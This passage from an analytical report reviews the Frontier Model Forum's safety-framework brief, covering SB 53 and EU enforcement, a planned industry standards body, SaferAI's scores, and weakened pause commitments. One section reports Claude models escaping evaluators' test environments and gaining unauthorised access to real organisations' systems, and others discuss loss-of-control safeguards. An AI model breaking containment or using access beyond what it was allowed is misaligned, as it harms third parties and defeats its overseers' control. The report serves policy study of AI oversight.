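The laws in turn give companies a reason to rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A 2026 framework may therefore resemble the brief only because the company was meeting legal requirements.

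The brief could still matter in California because SB 53 requires each developer to describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The law doesn't define the last term or mention the Forum, but the brief is an obvious candidate because six leading developers call it their preliminary consensus.

This gives the Forum's documents a little legal weight. A developer has to describe its approach to best practices, but it could presumably explain why it doesn't follow the Forum's. SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so a Forum recommendation becomes enforceable against a company that commits to it in its framework. The commitment is only as specific as the recommendation, so a company that adopts the brief's wording on external oversight has promised oversight only "as appropriate".

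The Forum has avoided calling its guidance a standard. In the third-party report, it describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" and adds that such standards don't yet exist. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that efforts to standardise frameworks were still under way.

Enforcement was at an early stage in late 2026. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which took effect in January. In November, Singer and colleagues still treated basic matters, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be, as choices for the state. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The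 fines are for breaking the Act, so the Commission can also fine companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025.

### A new standards body

Some of the Forum's members now want a body with more authority over standards. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

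The new authority would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan writes that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its planners haven't said how it would enforce these standards. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

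Li Jia (李佳), in a 2026 article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more details from The Information's report. The authority would specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, which is similar to what the Forum tried to do for the Seoul pledges. It might also test models itself, but the planners haven't decided how it would divide that work with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

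Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the same three Forum members that had frameworks before the brief. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft aren't among the reported founders, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed the idea of a joint public-private regulator. The planners don't expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments but could later if its models reach the relevant capabilities. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could shut competitors, especially developers of open models, out of standard-setting. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

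## What do outside critics say is missing or too weak?

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the brief itself. Critics write about the companies' frameworks or self-regulation in general, and researchers who cite the brief mostly use it as a reference on what a framework contains. The critics' objections apply to the brief only where its wording permits or encourages the weakness they describe, and the extent to which it does so varies a lot between objections.

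### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed critique comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues score twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework never mentions and 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total.

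Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would get 54%. All six companies behind the brief are among the twelve:

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
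| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best peer practice | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The median for these six companies is 20.5%, compared with 13.5% for the other six. The gap is weak evidence about the Forum's guidance, because the Forum's members include the two companies that have been writing frameworks the longest.

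Stelling and colleagues cite the brief, listed in their references as "Frontier Model Forum (2024)", for what frameworks typically contain, and they group it with other work that describes frameworks without scoring them. They also credit it with a phrase about "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks" that have yet to emerge, but the phrase isn't in the brief and may come from another Forum publication.

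The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the practices of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop them. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. They also score the written frameworks rather than what companies do, so a careful company with a terse framework scores badly, and companies aren't marked down for breaking their promises. They give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores don't measure quality either, so a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high to catch anything.

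The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Other raters rank companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking companies.

### Risks nobody has listed yet

Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on looking for previously unknown risks, and none scores above 10%. They test for dangers already on their lists. Campos and colleagues want developers to add open-ended red teaming, in which testers with enough time, expertise and access look for hazards outside any set category. They give the example of a model that can take in very long documents. A developer might check whether the model learned dangerous biology in training but miss that it can get the same knowledge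 from papers a user pastes in.

This objection applies to the brief. The Forum names two risk domains and says others may emerge, but it never asks companies to look for them. Its request for "an accurate picture of model risks" could be read to include this, though the only method it suggests is threat modelling. The Forum does call its list preliminary and non-exhaustive, but that doesn't tell a company how to complete it. It could have borrowed from OpenAI's 2023 framework, cited in the brief's first footnote, which set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk.

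The companies also offer little protection against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The median score for measures against it is 6%, the lowest for any kind of mitigation. Stelling and colleagues wanted safeguards but found research plans. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no road map, Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches", and OpenAI listed behaviours it would want to see in a safe model.

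The Forum's wording again makes it easy for companies to leave out safeguards against a model acting autonomously. The brief treats autonomy as a possible future domain, and its examples of mitigation concern theft and misuse, where a person does the harm. It is reasonable to reply that the science is young. No company could have described a proven safeguard in November 2024, and the Forum did address autonomous behaviour the following June. But a company that doesn't know how to control a dangerous model has even more reason to say in advance at what point it would stop.

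### Thresholds without a level of risk

Specialists in risk management object, more basically, that a capability threshold specifies when a company should act but not how much risk it will accept.

Campos and colleagues would have a company start by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as the probability and severity of harm over a period of time. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then works out, step by step, how a model could lead to that harm, and picks two things to measure. One indicates how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a hacking task, and the other how strong the safeguards are, such as how often they block harmful requests. The risk tolerance and the first measurement together determine how strong the safeguards must be.

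Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to cause harm using a company's model. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success with the model's help and none without it, and the company will accept one success a year. Its safeguards must then block that help in 90% of attempts. If the next model raises the success rate to 20%, they must block it in 95%. A company with no stated tolerance can't do this calculation, so it knows only that a model that has crossed a threshold needs "stronger" protection.

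None of the twelve frameworks sets a risk tolerance that combines probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found no company with a properly measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

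*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar view. It compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and finds the frameworks' thresholds "only implicitly connected to risk". A reader can't tell whether the fourth level for CBRN weapons is as dangerous as the fourth level for AI research, or how a company combines several test results into one judgement. The comparison also favours the frameworks in some ways. Some use a quick first test to decide whether a model needs a deeper one, which general standards rarely mention. The standards are also abstract, and their publishers may review them only every five years.

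Vague thresholds are a bigger problem when companies compete. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), outsiders often can't compare or audit companies' thresholds, so a company can justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. The paper develops ideas for common thresholds on cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research.

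This objection applies only partly to the brief. The Forum allows thresholds based on likelihood or severity, asks companies to explain the ones they choose, and promises further work on the subject. But it also wants companies to reduce risk "to an acceptable level" without asking them to say what that level is. Its best defence is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to make decisions with, which is the reason Koessler and colleagues gave for relying mainly on capability thresholds. Campos and colleagues partly concede this, since they treat full quantification as a long-term aim and would accept, for now, a described scenario with a probability attached. They also think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation, which no company can arrange by itself.

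SaferAI's own scores give the Forum some support on this point. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would still score only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest such maximum of the four headings. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) agree in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, but add that emerging practices may undermine established risk management.

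These critiques overlap a good deal. Most of Campos and colleagues work at SaferAI, as do three of the Oxford memo's authors and some of the *Open Problems* authors, so their agreement is closer to one school of thought than to several independent findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) drew on a much broader group of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. It calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks "uncertain" and notes that they typically lack explicit quantitative thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It also describes them as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use.

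### What happened to the promise to pause

The Forum wrote in 2024 that a commitment to restrict development and deployment was "present in all existing safety frameworks". A year later, that was no longer true. SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development, and it gave Cohere 0%. A table of frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists approval by an independent committee as NVIDIA's response to its highest risk score. Amazon's entry rules out only public deployment without appropriate safeguards.

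Anthropic has moved the furthest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By version 2.2, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

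Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by Anthropic's own safety roadmap, risk reports and arrangements for external review. Anthropic's reasons were that capability thresholds had proved hard to judge clearly, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also argued that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, because staff have a reason not to find danger if finding it would force a shutdown.

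Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but any company can do so without a framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same layout, including an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI has stayed closer to what the Forum described. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted only two versions of OpenAI's framework by September 2026, the second from April 2025. OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model at the critical level until its safeguards meet the required standard. But it doesn't promise to withdraw a model already in use, and its leaders can accept whatever risk remains. Like Anthropic's version 2.2, the framework lets the company judge its safeguards by what competitors do, on the grounds that the risk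 OpenAI itself adds is what matters.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the parts of its framework that Google DeepMind weakened in version 3.0, announced in September 2025 under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The new version covers more risks, including harmful manipulation, but it also allows small increases in risk relative to competitors as a justification for deployment and replaces three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind said it was balancing "safety with innovation". SaferAI scored the company's policy on halting development at 10%.

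The Forum raised a serious argument for these exits in June 2025, when it objected to fixed thresholds. If the careful company stops and the others don't, someone still builds the dangerous model, and the careful company has less money and influence to respond. But when every company measures itself against the rest, nobody has to stop first. A promise to pause if others do the same would avoid both problems, but somebody has to organise it. The Forum doesn't discuss competitors in the brief and tells companies in its table to commit to a pause, so on this point the brief is now stricter than the practice of a leading member.

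Revisions are also hard to follow from outside. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the changes that mattered; by a lenient standard, they missed 30%. The companies failed to identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%). The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded them independently.

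The Forum's guidance on updates doesn't ask companies to list their changes. The immaturity of the science doesn't justify this omission, because companies can publish a marked-up copy of the old text without any scientific progress. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each revision of its safety framework since version 2.2.

### Danger before release

A model can do harm before the public uses it. The Oxford memo points out that a company's internal use of its models may create severe risks, and testing can as well. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real organisations.

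The Forum addresses early danger by asking for assessments before and during training, but its brief treats a test only as a way to measure risk. Neither of its two example safeguards would have stopped a model from breaking out of a badly sealed test environment. Models in 2024 were much less able to do this, but a company drafting a framework from the brief today would still have to work out for itself how to contain a model during testing.

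### Who checks, and who writes the rules

SaferAI found the widest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where the median score is 20% and the best-practice score is 75%. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver give a board committee clear oversight of risk decisions. Banks and nuclear operators have had such arrangements for decades, so the Forum can't blame a lack of know-how. The brief's wording encourages this weakness. Apart from a quotation from the Seoul pledges, it uses "as appropriate" seven times, including in its request for oversight.

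Loose wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that this is often unclear, and named Anthropic and G42 as companies that had committed to outside reviews. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, leaving out whether they worked. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators wrote.

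Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with the general direction but thought the details were unfinished.

Both commitments go further than the brief, which leaves external oversight to each company's judgement. But evaluators who get access may still not be free to publish what they find.

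Critics of self-regulation think the main problem is that companies write their own rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI companies design their own commitments, define the risks these cover, choose the evaluation criteria and revise all of it unilaterally. When one company weakens its standards, competition puts pressure on others to follow. The paper rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six dimensions of governance and strained on the other two.

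The brief fits this description closely. Six developers agreed on it through the Forum, which they fund and whose board they appoint, and they drew on their own frameworks. The Forum mentions "expert input" but names no outside contributor. It could answer that hardly anyone else had experience of running such a framework in 2024, and that it offered the brief as a starting point for public discussion. The paper's claim that companies have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions is too strong, since signatories of the EU Code have to send model reports to the AI Office. But California's SB 53 still lets each developer choose its own thresholds.
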